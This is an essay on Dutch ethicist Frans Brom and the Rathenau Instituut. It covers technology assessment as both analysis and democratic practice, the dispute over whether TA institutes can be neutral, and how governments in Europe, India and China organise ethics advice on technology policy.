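# Frans Brom on technology assessment as democratic and parliamentary practice

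## Frans Brom, the Rathenau Instituut and technology assessment

Frans Brom (born 1963) is a Dutch ethicist who works on how the study of new technology can serve a parliament and public debate about it. From 2007 to 2015 he headed technology assessment at the Rathenau Instituut in The Hague, the publicly funded institute that informs the Dutch parliament and public about science and technology. He then became secretary and director of the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), an independent advisory body. Brom co-wrote much of his work, and a good part of the relevant writing appeared under an institution's name, so any account of his views has to keep track of who wrote what.

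Technology assessment (TA) is the study of a technology's possible effects on society, done to inform decisions and debate about it. EPTA, the European network of organisations that do this work for parliaments, defines TA in *What is Technology Assessment?* as "a scientific, interactive and communicative process" that aims to help form public and political opinion. As an interactive and communicative process, TA involves more than expert forecasting. An assessor gathers the knowledge that policymakers need, sets up the dialogue in which people form their opinions, and helps to arrange the procedures through which they reach a decision. In a self-evaluation of its work from 2000 to 2005, the Rathenau Instituut (2006) counted complex systems already in use, as well as new inventions, as subjects of TA.

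Parliamentary TA is technology assessment intended mainly to inform members of parliament and the public debate around them. EPTA's *The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment Network* explains that some parliaments have a permanent committee for it and some have a unit within their own administration. Others, including the Dutch parliament, rely on an independent institute with a mandate to advise them.

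A national electronic patient record shows why a parliament might want such help. It lets a hospital doctor on a night shift open the file that a patient's family doctor keeps. Engineers can estimate how often the system will fail and how hard it will be to break into, and medical researchers can estimate how many prescribing errors it will prevent. But even with complete and undisputed technical data, members of parliament would still have to decide whether patients must consent in advance, who besides the treating doctor may see the file, and how much confidentiality to give up to prevent a given number of errors.

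The Dutch parliament's handling of such a record went badly at first. An official evaluation committee concluded in QANU's *Report regarding the Evaluation of the Rathenau Instituut 2006-2011* (2013) that members of the House of Representatives had formed their opinions before they had proper information, and that facts could no longer change them. The Senate later brought in the Rathenau Instituut and was very pleased with its contribution. The debate on nanotechnology went better. Institute staff visited the House early, with reliable facts and some provocative questions, and the committee credited them with contributing to a high-level debate. The committee concluded that timing matters. However, its evidence came from interviews and the institute's self-evaluation, and it conceded that the institute's influence is hard to trace. The two cases are therefore more useful as illustrations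 of parliamentary TA than as proof of its effect.

### From Washington to The Hague

EPTA credits the US Congress with pioneering this kind of work. In October 1972 Congress established its own agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), to give early indications of the good and bad effects of technologies it might have to legislate on. It did so because it was short of expertise. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), quotes Representative Chuck Mosher, who complained in the 1972 House debate that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

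Over two decades the OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Many readers found them balanced and authoritative. Critics found them slow and costly, and some considered them biased. Others objected that the public had too little say and that the office was inconsistent in identifying ethical and social implications. The main complaint in the debate that ended the agency was that it duplicated the work of other bodies. Congress, which was trying to shrink government, withdrew its funding, and the agency closed on 29 September 1995, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy*. Congress did not repeal the law that established the agency. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive it, but the final budget act included no money for it.

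In 1980 Gerhart Rathenau, chairman of a Dutch advisory group on the social consequences of microelectronics, gave technology assessment an early push by pointing to its importance. In 1986 the education ministry founded the Nederlandse Organisatie voor Technologisch Aspectenonderzoek (NOTA). This history is in the explanatory note to the revised founding decree, the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Instellingbesluit Rathenau Instituut* (2009). Because a minister had created NOTA, it needed guarantees of its independence from the government, unlike the OTA, which Congress had created for itself.

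NOTA's purpose was to open decisions about science and technology to people other than experts and officials. According to the Rathenau Instituut's self-evaluation, more criteria should count in these decisions, including unintended effects and moral questions, and citizens and civil organisations should have a say alongside scientists and engineers. NOTA was a founding member of EPTA in 1990, according to *Cross-European Technology Assessment*. In 1994 a new decree renamed it after Rathenau and added the term "technology assessment" to its remit, to make clear that it should contribute to public debate and political judgement, including on ethical aspects.

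The institute's second task, from 2004, was to study the science system, meaning how a country funds, organises and evaluates its research. The cabinet wanted this because the lack of an integrated and accessible analysis hampered both science policy and communication with parliament. It chose the Rathenau Instituut because the institute already mapped developments in science and technology, as the ministry explained in the decree for a steering group on the new task, the *Instellingsbesluit Stuurgroep 'Begeleiding Science System Assessment Rathenau Instituut'* (2005). QANU's report dates the task to 2004 and the note to the 2009 decree dates it to 2005. According to the self-evaluation, the dates differ because the minister announced the plan in the science budget for 2004 and preparations began that summer, but the department did not open until autumn 2005. It opened with four people and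 had eighteen by the end of 2011. Technology assessment was therefore no longer the institute's only task when Brom arrived to head one of its two research departments.

### Money, independence and clients

The state pays for most of the institute's work. In 2025 the institute had an income of €7.1 million, according to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). The education ministry supplied €6.0 million of that through the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW), and €1.1 million came from outside, mainly for projects funded by the EU, ministries and research funders. The institute aims to keep outside funding to at most 20 per cent of its basic grant; in 2025 it was 18 per cent. It first checks each outside project against the tasks in its founding decree and conditions such as the freedom to publish the results. An older entry in EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary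 TA Institutions* lists about 50 staff and a budget of around €5 million a year, which is probably closer to the institute's size in Brom's time.

A ministry funds the Rathenau Instituut, and the ministry's 2009 decree protects the institute's independence from the minister mostly through procedure. The minister appoints the board, but the board nominates its own new members, a right that previously belonged to the academy and the WRR. The board sets the work programme after consulting the minister, who forwards it to parliament with an opinion. The decree gives the minister no veto over topics. The academy employs the staff and manages the institute, but must safeguard its independence in matters of content. The academy can withhold consent to the budget only if it gives reasons. If the academy and the institute disagree over independence, either may go to the minister, who can appoint a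 mediator whose advice binds both.

These rules protect the content of the institute's work better than its funding. Being housed at the academy also creates a potential conflict, because the academy belongs to the science system that the institute has to study. The committee behind the QANU report recognised this but could not find a better home. During the committee's inquiry, the chairman of the institute's board became state secretary at the education ministry, the institute's main funder. This indicates how close the institute is to its funder, though it is not evidence of interference. Most of the people the committee interviewed nevertheless counted independence among the institute's most valuable assets.

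The institute also distinguished independence from neutrality. In a footnote to its self-evaluation, it argued that analysis leads to findings, which should show what the options are, what they imply and which of them are dead ends. The 2013 committee insisted that the institute be politically neutral at all times and never share results with only one member of parliament or a few. These positions are compatible if neutrality means treating parties alike, since an institute can tell every party that a particular policy will fail, but they are harder to reconcile if it means supplying facts and leaving every judgement to others. Some of the institute's partners wanted it to supply only facts, while others valued it as a dissenting voice.

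The decree singles out both houses of the Dutch parliament and the European Parliament as audiences for the institute, within a wider duty to public debate. According to Rathenau Instituut's *About us*, the institute works for them on request and on its own initiative. Evaluators have disagreed about its audience. A committee in 1999 wanted a broader audience than parliament. The 2013 committee held that informing parliament is the institute's primary function, and that its work with the general public should always support that function. It also found that many members of parliament had never heard of the institute, partly because four elections in ten years had repeatedly brought in new members.

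In the years under review, the institute had shifted its effort from citizen participation to the media, after finding that participation did not necessarily contribute to public and political debate. It still involves citizens, and in November 2025 it brought together fifty people from Friesland and Flevoland to discuss digital technology and the future of democracy.

### Brom's route to the institute

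Brom came to technology assessment as an ethicist of biotechnology. He taught and researched ethics at Utrecht University from 1991 to 2007, and received his doctorate there in 1997 with *Onherstelbaar verbeterd* ("Irreparably improved"), a thesis on animal biotechnology as a moral problem. According to the WRR's profile of him, he held a chair in life-science ethics at Wageningen University from 2004 to 2009. He had also studied some philosophy of law. This background suited the Rathenau Instituut, whose remit expressly included the ethical side of new technology.

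Brom also arrived when the institute wanted senior researchers who knew public debate and policy advice. The evaluators of 1999 had thought the institute too small for a research function of its own and had advised it to hire outsiders. By 2006 experience had led the institute to the opposite conclusion, because without research of their own its staff could not react quickly to events or speak in the media as experts. Brom took over the department the next year, and by the time of the 2013 evaluation the institute had built up its own expertise and depended less on universities. While head of the department, he also held an endowed chair at Utrecht in the ethics of technology assessment, from 2010 to 2015.

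Brom, appointed by royal decree, became secretary and director of the WRR on 15 August 2015. The move changed his audience, because the Rathenau Instituut works mainly for parliament, while the WRR advises the government on large social and policy questions.

### Who wrote what

The main texts have the following authors:

- the 1997 thesis on animal biotechnology: Brom alone;
- a 2007 journal article on ethical tools for public deliberation about agricultural biotechnology: Volkert Beekman and Brom;
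- the 2012 encyclopedia article on technology assessment: Rinie van Est, a research coordinator at the institute, and Brom;
- the 2015 chapter on ethics debates in technology policy: Brom with co-authors;
- the Rathenau Instituut's reports from 2007 to 2015: colleagues or the institute as a body, except where a report lists Brom among its authors;
- the WRR's reports on digital technology: the council, which Brom served as secretary.

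Brom ran the department that produced many of the institute's reports, but he controlled too little for them to be treated as indirect statements of his own opinions. The board chose the themes after regular consultation with a programme council of people from academia, business, politics and journalism, according to EPTA's profile of the institute. The director, Jan Staman, handled day-to-day management, and the 2013 committee gave him, too, much of the credit for getting research across to policymakers. The draft of the Rathenau Instituut's *Werkprogramma 2011-2012* (2010), from the middle of Brom's tenure, opens with the names of the board members and lists Staman as secretary and the institute as publisher.

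The institute has credited individual researchers for some of its studies. In 2000 it named Tsjalling Swierstra as the author of a study of the Dutch cloning debate, though its publication list for that year gives no personal authors for its short "messages to parliament". In 2025 its report on online tracking, which the House of Representatives had requested, credited five authors and two contributors. If the same custom held in between, a report from Brom's years presents its researchers' findings, within a programme that the board had set and sometimes in answer to a question from parliament.

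Even so, Brom very likely helped shape much of it. The 2013 committee complained that the choice of topics depended heavily on individual staff members, and the head of technology assessment would be an obvious one. But influencing the choice of topics does not mean agreeing with every recommendation, and a head may well defend a report that he would have written differently. The co-authored texts are better evidence of Brom's views because he put his name to them, although nobody outside the collaboration can tell which sentences are his.

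## Technology assessment as analysis and as democratic practice

Brom deals most directly with the purpose of TA in "Technology Assessment: Analytic and Democratic Practice", an article he wrote with Rinie van Est for the *Encyclopedia of Applied Ethics* (2012). Several later works, some by van Est, draw on the article and together give the main steps of its argument.

### The argument from democratic deficits

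Modern states have usually kept the promotion of technology apart from its control. Researchers, companies and the ministries that fund them develop new technology on the assumption that it brings progress, and regulators deal with harmful side effects later. The choice of what to develop is then treated as a technical matter, and few outsiders have a say in it. Van Est and Brom describe the history of TA as a series of attempts to address "the democratic deficits of the modern practice of managing technology" (quoted in Delvenne and Parotte, 2018, *Breaking the myth of neutrality*). They place its origins in a period when environmentalists, feminists, opponents of nuclear power and patients' groups were demanding a say in decisions that affected them.

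The OTA addressed a gap in expertise between the legislature and the executive, which had far more to draw on. In *Seeing Technology Assessment with New Eyes*, Van Est, Nentwich and colleagues (2016) cite the 2012 article when they call the founding of the OTA an attempt to strengthen representative democracy. "Attempt" is accurate, because Congress's purpose in founding the agency does not show that the agency achieved it.

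In Denmark and the Netherlands, people also saw controversies over technology as a problem between politicians and the wider public. A better-informed parliament would not solve that problem, so public education and debate became central to TA there, and both countries experimented early with citizen participation. Another approach, constructive TA, is meant to influence a technology while engineers are still designing it. Van Est and Brom write that its purpose is "to create a new democratic negotiating space" between the designers and the people the technology will affect.

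These remedies can conflict. If a citizens' panel recommends one thing and an elected parliament prefers another, following the panel gives some citizens more say but reduces the influence of representatives whom everyone could vote for. Van Est and Brom treat representation as the most politically sensitive issue in participatory TA. Calling something a "deficit" presupposes a standard of democracy, and their argument alone is not enough to decide which standard to use.

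### Who takes part

In *Embracing Variety*, Ganzevles, van Est and Nentwich (2014) sort TA practices by their methods and participants. In classical TA, experts analyse the likely effects of a technology and report to decision-makers. In expert-stakeholder TA, experts still do the analysis, but companies, campaign groups and others with an interest help define the issues and policy alternatives. The OTA moved to this model within a few years of its founding, partly to counter accusations of bias.

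Participatory TA involves citizens or interested groups in the assessment itself. A well-known method is the consensus conference, in which a small panel of lay people questions experts and then writes its own report. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, participation helps people who otherwise have little voice in science policy reach informed judgements, and it deepens the social and ethical analysis.

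Classical TA of an electronic patient record would involve engineers and medical researchers. Expert-stakeholder TA would add doctors' associations, insurers and patients' organisations. Participatory TA could also include people who belong to no organisation, such as someone who rarely sees a doctor and has never thought about who can read their record.

Ganzevles and his co-authors describe methods that build on one another, with analysis always at the base and meetings or public debate added to it. Outsiders can also influence an institute without joining any of its projects. Van Est and colleagues list nine routes, including funding, a seat on the board, the work programme and the review of reports. They asked European institutes to estimate, in percentages, how involved parliament, government, science and society were in their work. Of the fifteen possible combinations of these four,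 they found five in use. Although self-reported, the percentages suggest that counting citizens' panels is a poor way to judge how open an institute is.

Political enthusiasm for participation has also risen and fallen. In the 1990s politicians hoped it would lend legitimacy to difficult choices on which science could offer only uncertain evidence. Around 2000 they began to ask for proof that participation worked. TA organisations became more concerned with showing their impact. The definition of TA that EPTA uses became standard after a European project of that period.

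### An accurate report and a fair panel

The title of the 2012 article joins two standards. TA has to get the facts right as analysis and, as democratic practice, let the people affected by a decision contest the reasoning behind it. The pairing has roots in liberal political thought, which, as Hennen and Nierling (2015) explain in *Taking Stock of TA in Europe and Abroad*, bases legitimate policy on both the sovereignty of the people and reason, in the form of objective scientific knowledge. Two imaginary cases show why neither standard can replace the other.

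Suppose a team of experts correctly calculates how many prescribing errors a national patient record would prevent, but keeps its data and assumptions confidential. Patients' organisations cannot check whether the team considered people who will stop telling their doctor about an addiction because a pharmacist might read about it. Even if they accept the figure, they may think the team asked too narrow a question. Members of parliament who rely on the report will have a correct answer to a question that somebody else chose for them, and a more accurate figure would not change that.

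Suppose that an institute draws a panel of citizens by lot, gives them plenty of time and lets every side speak. The institute briefs them that only the treating doctor can open a patient's file, when in fact any pharmacist can too. The panel decides that patients need not consent in advance. The procedure was fair, but the panel approved a system with tighter access than the one being built. If the members wrote down that their approval depended on limited access, parliament can still use that condition, though not the recommendation.

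Correcting the panel's facts takes expertise, which raises the same problem as the confidential report. If the panel has to take the organiser's experts on trust, it cannot contest their analysis any more than the patients' organisations could. A panel that can choose its own experts is better able to do so.

Something similar happened in Bulgaria in 2012, when parliament set up a temporary committee on shale gas, the natural gas held in shale rock. The committee held three hearings with outside experts and invited both scientists and campaign groups, but critics still doubted its objectivity and impartiality. According to van Est and colleagues, the process seems to have lacked an objective analysis that brought together what the committee had heard. This is a single case, which they report only briefly, but it suggests that hearing all sides is not enough to win trust.

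### Brom's activities in 2012 and 2013

Brom's own work in these years involved members of parliament, interested groups and the public. Utrecht University's list of his activities, *Prof. dr. Frans Brom*, gives little more than titles, roles and dates. In 2013 he advised a member of parliament on the current state of the debate about embryo selection, which means testing embryos made by IVF and choosing which to implant. On 26 April he organised a political café, an informal public discussion, on synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological systems. He also took part in discussions about shale gas, on 22 August with what the list calls a "large stakeholder" and on 1 September with a stakeholder from public administration. On 31 October he spoke at a shale gas congress.

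The advice on embryo selection was about the state of the debate, not how to vote. It still raises a question about equal treatment, given the 2013 evaluators' rule against sharing results with only one member. Briefing one member on arguments that are already public need not break that rule, but it gives that member help that others may not have had. The list does not record whether Brom offered other parties the same briefing.

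On 13 April 2012 Brom gave a talk called "Trustworthy & controversial: TA as analytic and democratic process" at the US Government Accountability Office, which audits and investigates for Congress. The subtitle is almost the same as the title of the encyclopedia article, so he was evidently presenting the same subject to an American audience. It is unclear from the title how he thought TA could be both trustworthy and controversial. Another of his 2012 talks was called, in translation, "Is TA still about the citizen?", a pointed question given the institute's own shift towards the media.

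### Influence and independence from 2012 to 2016

The *Evaluation of the Rathenau Instituut 2012-2016* (2017) covers the years of these activities. In August 2017 the education ministry appointed a committee to carry out the evaluation, and the committee reported that December. Brom had left about sixteen months before the end of the period it covers.

The committee had no agreed indicators because the institute had decided not to use the academic evaluation protocol, or any other, in its self-evaluation. The committee relied heavily on that self-evaluation and on an image survey and a media analysis that the institute had commissioned. It also did some background research, held interviews, made a one-day visit, and had three outside experts each review one publication. It invited eight members of parliament to take part. One gave an interview and seven did not reply.

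The evidence was therefore weakest on the institute's main audience. In focus groups for the image survey, the institute scored 72 per cent for its impact on policy but only 33 per cent for its impact on political debate. The one member the committee interviewed thought the institute was still not very visible. In its summary, the committee wrote that the institute's visibility and impact in political debate had clearly increased since 2015, but in the body of the report it called the qualitative results inconclusive and wrote only that the relationship with parliament "seems to have been strengthened". The cautious version fits the evidence better. Brom was at the institute for only part of 2015, the year from which the committee dated the reported improvement.

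The best example of influence is the institute's report *Working on the Robot Society* (2015). A committee of the House of Representatives had asked what scientists knew about the effect of technology on employment. All the parties had seats on the committee that supervised the study, and its members described the report as "from all of them". The House had time to study the subject before the ministry drew up its policy, and then asked the government for a response. This account comes from the institute's self-evaluation, but it is specific enough to show how members' involvement and early timing can make a study useful to parliament.

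The committee was more confident about independence. The people it consulted generally praised the institute as impartial. The institute had no standard protocol for impartiality, but its managers personally checked that reports kept policy options separate from policy recommendations. The academy that housed the institute no longer wanted to be responsible for a body that did no basic research, and the committee recommended that the institute become a separate foundation.

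That line is hard to maintain. According to the committee, the institute said it gives no recommendations because it would then have to choose positions. Yet in the same account, it listed the freedom to give recommendations, "both solicited and unsolicited", among the benefits of its independence.

### The dispute over neutrality

Delvenne and Parotte, of the University of Liège, call TA's claim to neutrality a myth. They argue that an institute takes political positions long before it decides whether to recommend anything. TA organisations tend to favour broader participation in decisions, which is a political preference. Their choice of subjects, such as "sustainable consumption", implies a view of what a good society is. One European policy report on ageing even urged governments to create a culture of volunteering.

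Delvenne and Parotte also argue that claiming neutrality does not protect TA organisations. The OTA worked for both parties, yet some Republicans accused it of bias when they closed it. In Flanders, a conservative majority came to power in 2009, and the regional parliament later abolished its TA institute to save money. The survival of four parliamentary institutes had been under discussion, but only this one closed. Some politicians still associated it with the socialists and greens who had championed it.

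They therefore want TA organisations to state their values openly and identify their allies and adversaries. They take this idea from the political philosopher Chantal Mouffe, who holds that conflict is a permanent part of democracy and that opponents should treat each other as legitimate adversaries instead of enemies. On this view, TA organisations should strengthen their allies and weaken their adversaries.

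The first part of the argument is convincing. Nobody can choose topics, methods and participants without some idea of what matters, and van Est and Brom had already called TA a democratic practice, which is not a neutral description. The evidence that neutrality fails to protect institutes is weaker. Two closures cannot show how many institutes have survived because parties trusted them, as Delvenne and Parotte acknowledge in a footnote. The Flemish case is also evidence against their remedy. The socialists were known allies who had long supported the institute, yet they and every other party except the greens approved its closure. Delvenne and Parotte could reply that allies have little reason to take risks for an organisation that presents itself as neutral, but that is a guess about what the socialists would have done.

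Delvenne and Parotte argue convincingly that TA is not free of values, but their case against treating all parties alike is much weaker. They accept that an institute may lean to the left and still work for parliament as a whole. But an institute that tried to weaken some parties would struggle to keep serving all of them. It would soon lose the ability to produce reports like the one on robots and work, which every party helped supervise.

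Van Est reached a different answer in *Thinking parliamentary technology assessment politically* (2019), written alone after Brom had left the institute. Van Est agrees that parliamentary TA is political, but ties it to democratic ideals, not to particular allies. On this account, democratic policymaking depends on the exercise of power, on scientific work to understand a problem, and on participation and deliberation. Ideals such as political equality, truth and citizen participation should guide these activities. Politicians may support, ignore or undermine these ideals, and van Est thinks support for parliamentary TA is very unlikely where they mostly ignore or undermine them.

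This gives an institute a reason to defend honest argument without joining a political camp. It also leaves room for populists who accept democratic ideals. But the difference from Delvenne and Parotte narrows when one party openly attacks science or political equality, because an institute that defends those ideals will then oppose that party in practice, even if it does not intend to.

Delvenne and Parotte later moderated their position in *Technology assessment and democratic theories* (2024), a review of the theories of democracy behind TA. They proposed combining Mouffe's ideas with older theories of deliberation while keeping the appearance of neutrality that many institutes value. They cite van Est and Brom for the view that TA draws mainly on Jürgen Habermas, who hoped that people could reach agreement by exchanging reasons as equals, and Benjamin Barber, who wanted citizens to govern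 themselves directly in at least some matters.

Delvenne and Parotte think this tradition has reached an impasse. Most people decline invitations to participate, and those who accept often belong to an elite. The exercises are expensive, their effects are hard to measure, and politicians can ignore the results without giving reasons. Most parliamentary TA offices have since turned to quicker and cheaper methods. These are serious objections to participatory TA as a remedy for democratic deficits, but they do little to weaken the case for using TA to inform a legislature.

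The review also points out that Habermas and Barber developed their ideas with little regard for parliaments, and sometimes against them, even though members of parliament are the main audience of parliamentary TA. Van Est and Brom's account of the OTA partly fills that gap, because it treats helping elected representatives question the government as a democratic task in its own right.

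## The place of ethics in technology policy

Some of the questions that members of parliament ask a government about a new technology are moral, and someone has to raise these and think them through beforehand. In a 2015 chapter, Brom, Sachin Chaturvedi, Miltos Ladikas and Wenxia Zhang described how governments organise that work. The chapter came out of an EU-funded project that compared ethics debates in Europe, India and China, with background papers by researchers from each region. The European papers covered only Britain, Germany and the Netherlands (Brom co-wrote the Dutch one), so "Europe" in the chapter mostly means three rich countries with well-established advisory bodies.

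The four authors wanted to know whether official attention to ethics affects how governments regulate technology or is only lip service. They sorted the committees' work into three tasks rather than listing every committee, because governments create, merge and abolish committees too often for a list to stay accurate.

### Governance, deliberation and reflection

Ethical governance means turning accepted moral standards into rules and checking that people follow them. The Indian Council of Medical Research, for example, issued guidelines in 2006 that require researchers to respect the autonomy of human participants, benefit them, avoid harming them and treat them justly. India's Department of Biotechnology sets punishments for research misconduct.

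Ethical deliberation means raising and debating new moral questions and the social aims of technology policy. A European advisory committee does this when it warns a government that a new technology threatens privacy. Brom had experience of such work, as Utrecht University lists him from 2003 as a member of the subcommittee on ethics and social aspects of the Dutch commission on genetic modification.

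Ethical reflection is the continuing academic and public examination of the values that governance and deliberation draw on. One example from Brom's earlier work on animals is "Brave New Birds" (2002), in which Bernice Bovenkerk, Brom and Babs van den Bergh imagine engineered lumps of living chicken tissue that only lay eggs. Animal ethicists explain the feeling that this would be wrong by appealing to the animal's "integrity". Bovenkerk, Brom and van den Bergh conclude that the idea cannot do everything its defenders want but does make reasoned argument possible.

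The egg-laying tissue also shows how the tasks depend on one another. An ethics committee that applies a rule against animal suffering would have no grounds to object, because the tissue presumably cannot suffer. If people still object, someone has to put the objection to policymakers (deliberation), and someone has to work out whether it makes sense (reflection). If it does, parliament can write a new rule for the committee to apply. Deliberation and reflection are therefore needed to identify what the existing rule misses, and governance is needed to bring the argument about integrity out of the journals and into policy.

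Ethical analysis can also come after a law is made. Swiss voters put the "dignity of creatures" into their constitution, and three philosophers then wrote an expert opinion for the government to clarify the phrase. Brom published comments on that opinion in 2000.

*Ethics-policy advisory ecosystems* (Pykett, Antanavičiūte and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes bodies that advise governments on new moral questions from research ethics committees, which apply established standards. Where the line falls depends on the country, because a question that is routine compliance in one can be largely undiscussed in another. For example, Brom and his co-authors found national laws and institutional ethics committees for animal experiments in both Europe and India, but little discussion of the subject in China.

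### Protecting values and setting aims

The regions differ most in deliberation. European advisory bodies generally accept that a competitive economy needs new technology, and then warn of threats to social values and fundamental rights. One example is a 2014 motion in the Dutch Senate. In India, debate about values is part of deciding what science is for. The government promised to spread the benefits of technology widely in each of its science policy statements of 1958, 1983, 2003 and 2013, and in the last it called for solutions that as many people as possible can obtain and afford.

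The European and Indian approaches would raise different first questions about an electronic patient record, and a government could answer either one well while neglecting the other. The first question would be who might see a patient's file without permission under the European approach, and whether the record does anything for a village that has no clinic under the Indian one.

The authors also see the Indian pattern in China, but with less support. Their evidence for China is largely official strategy and statements by leaders, such as President Jiang Zemin's remark in 2000 that advances in science should serve the interests of humankind. Such statements do not show that anyone debated these aims. The Indian evidence has a similar weakness, because it comes mainly from policy statements. The authors acknowledge that few studies have evaluated whether India put its promises of access and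 inclusion into practice.

They use a dispute over genetically modified rice to show what can happen without early public debate. China had grown modified cotton since the 1990s, and the government strongly supported the technology. In August 2009 the agriculture ministry approved safety certificates for two varieties of modified rice and one of maize. Greenpeace publicised the decision, and a large public backlash followed, partly fed by unverified media reports. In March 2010 a centre at Peking University published an open letter from scholars in the humanities and social sciences, who objected that the certificates lacked adequate evidence. They warned that commercial planting would threaten China's food security and its control over its food supply. Acceptance of modified food among urban consumers fell in the following years.

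The backlash is more striking because the Chinese public generally thinks well of science. In surveys that the same project compared, 89 per cent of Chinese respondents agreed that science and technology make life healthier, easier and more comfortable, against 66 per cent of Europeans.

Brom and his co-authors conclude that China and India could learn from Europe's early warnings and methods of public participation, and that Europe could learn from India to debate values when setting its research agenda, before there is a product to object to. The advice to Europe is more persuasive. The rice dispute shows that the Chinese ministry failed to anticipate objections, but not that a European-style committee would have prevented the conflict. Europe had such committees and still fought for years over genetically modified crops, a fight that Brom and his co-authors use as their main example of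 how ethical debate has grown there. An early warning might have told the ministry that people cared about control of the food supply, but the ministry would still have had to decide how to respond.

### Advising in public

The authors argue that ethics advisory committees institutionalise ethics debate "if, and only if, they advise publicly", because other people can publicly challenge a committee's arguments once it has made them public.

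Suppose a confidential committee persuades a minister that shops must label modified rice so that customers can avoid it. The minister has changed the policy for a moral reason, and perhaps for the better. But farmers who expect to lose sales never see the argument, and members of parliament cannot ask whether the committee considered them. The committee has brought ethics into policy without opening a debate, so the first claim holds as long as "debate" means public debate. Someone who judges committees by their influence would still rate this one highly. If the minister then repeats the committee's reasons in parliament, members can challenge them there even though the advice remains secret. The reasoning has to be public, but the committee does not have to be the one to publish it.

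When advice is secret, it is also harder for outsiders to tell whether the advisers are still independent. In *Engaged philosopher*, a chapter of a book he published in 2026, Brom argues that ethicists who help policymakers find common ground must keep enough distance to continue challenging established policy.

A committee could publish a careful report on the rice that anyone could challenge, and everyone might still ignore it. The reason given therefore supports only the weaker claim that publication makes debate possible. For publication to be enough, somebody would also have to be obliged to respond, for instance under a rule that the minister must reply to parliament within three months.

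Good arguments can be influential without such a rule, but reputation helps. The Institute of Medicine's *Public Moral Discourse* (1995) attributes the influence of a US presidential ethics commission partly to its prestige as a national body and partly to its persuasive moral reasoning. A little-known committee with equally good arguments might not find readers.

Public advice can narrow a debate if a minister uses it to suggest that experts have settled the moral question. The philosopher Mary Warnock wrote in 1988 that "there is no such thing as an ethical expert" (quoted by Pykett and colleagues). If she was right, a committee's authority rests on its arguments, and readers need to see those arguments to judge how much weight its advice deserves. But publishing them does not prevent misuse. Brom (2025), in *Ethicists in Animal Welfare Policy*, warns that in a polarised dispute, such as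 the one over ritual slaughter, political camps may use an ethicist's work against their opponents.

### Activity and effect

Brom and his co-authors answer their question about lip service by pointing to a broad discussion in all three regions of how to institutionalise ethics. They found many kinds of bodies doing this work, from committees inside government departments to influential independent organisations. This is evidence of activity, but not of its effect. To show an effect, they would need cases in which a government changed a rule or dropped a project after receiving ethical advice, and some reason to think it would not have done so without that advice.

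Later research has not filled the gap. Pykett and colleagues report a count of 124 national ethics committees in 100 countries by 2019, and they describe the common claim that such committees have little impact on practice as empirically untested. Some critics they cite regard the committees as purely symbolic and as a way of legitimising policy. Pykett and colleagues interviewed 60 ethics advisers and civil servants in Australia, Germany and Britain about how advice to government works. These interviews can show why a committee struggled to get policymakers' attention, but people who give or commission advice are not the best judges of whether it made a difference. It therefore remains unproven whether the committees influence policy or only pay lip service to ethics.

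The defence is strongest for governance, where researchers who break the rules can lose a grant or a job, although a rule that nobody enforces is also lip service. Promises about social aims are easier to make and harder to check. They can still have some use, because if an Indian programme reaches only the cities, its opponents can quote the government's own commitment to inclusion.

### Tools for debating values

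Before he joined the Rathenau Instituut, Brom worked on more practical ways to bring ethics into policy. In *Ethical Tools to Support Systematic Public Deliberations*, Beekman and Brom (2007) argue that differing moral outlooks drive the dispute over agricultural biotechnology, so the science alone cannot explain it. They also argue that society holds several overlapping debates with different participants, and that an issue central to one may be missing from another. They therefore call for "ethical tools", practical instruments that help people deal with moral questions systematically. Some are for public consultation, some for official decision-making and some for communication about values between companies in the food chain.

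The tools came from a European research project in which Utrecht's Ethics Institute was a partner. EST-Frame's *Ethical Bio-TA Tools project* lists four: the consensus conference, a kit for companies to examine their moral responsibilities, the ethical Delphi, in which experts exchange arguments over several rounds, and the ethical matrix. The matrix is a table with a row for each affected group and a column for each moral principle. For rice modified to resist insects, part of it might look like this:

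| | Well-being | Autonomy | Fairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farmers | Smaller losses to insects | Freedom to grow other varieties | Seed that small farms can afford |
| Consumers | Safe food | Labels that let them refuse it | Unmodified rice at a similar price |

The matrix makes it harder to discuss safety without considering choice. But it assigns no weights to the cells, so two people can agree on every entry and still disagree about whether to allow the rice. The result also depends on who chose the rows. A matrix without a row for farmers who grow unmodified rice would leave out the risk that pollen from neighbouring fields reaches their crop.

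In *Ethics facilitator*, another chapter of the 2026 book, Brom still recommends the matrix, but thinks ethicists must also consider the social, historical, legal, political and factual context. Cotton (2014), in *Ethical Tools*, observes that few tools of this kind have been developed and tested enough to establish whether they can support policy decisions, citing Beekman and Brom.

### Values inside the assessment

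The choice of rows is a small example of a wider criticism. In *Making the invisible visible Normativities in and of technology assessment*, Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden (2019) argue that TA tends to hide its own values. Pierre Delvenne also took part in the neutrality dispute, but this criticism is more detailed about how projects work.

The organisers of a TA project choose whom to invite and what rules the discussion will follow, usually without opening those choices to debate. They also tend to ask citizens about values but let experts select and present the facts. In some workshops with interested groups, participants mostly discussed start-up firms and regulation. Lay people in other projects talked about the good life, but plans for action rarely included their views. Technology developers often play down concerns that are hard to measure, such as whether a food is natural.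 Lucivero and colleagues want participants to be able to discuss the terms on which they take part, and TA organisations to examine their own idea of a good decision.

The three tasks partly answer this criticism. Deliberation gives people a place to raise concerns about naturalness, and Lucivero and colleagues name the ethical toolbox among the attempts to bring such moral issues into TA. Reflection could include the assessors' own values, but Brom and his co-authors mostly direct it at research standards, emerging technologies and social justice. They ask how to organise public participation, where many of the hidden choices are made, but leave the question open. Publishing advice helps only if the committee also explains how it chose its question and participants.

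The 2015 publication's own recommendation, that public participation in China and India serve as an "early warning system" for ethical issues, has the same problem. A ministry could use that system to reconsider whether to approve a crop, or to learn how best to present an approval it has already decided on. The term "early warning" covers both uses, and participants would want to know which one the ministry intended.

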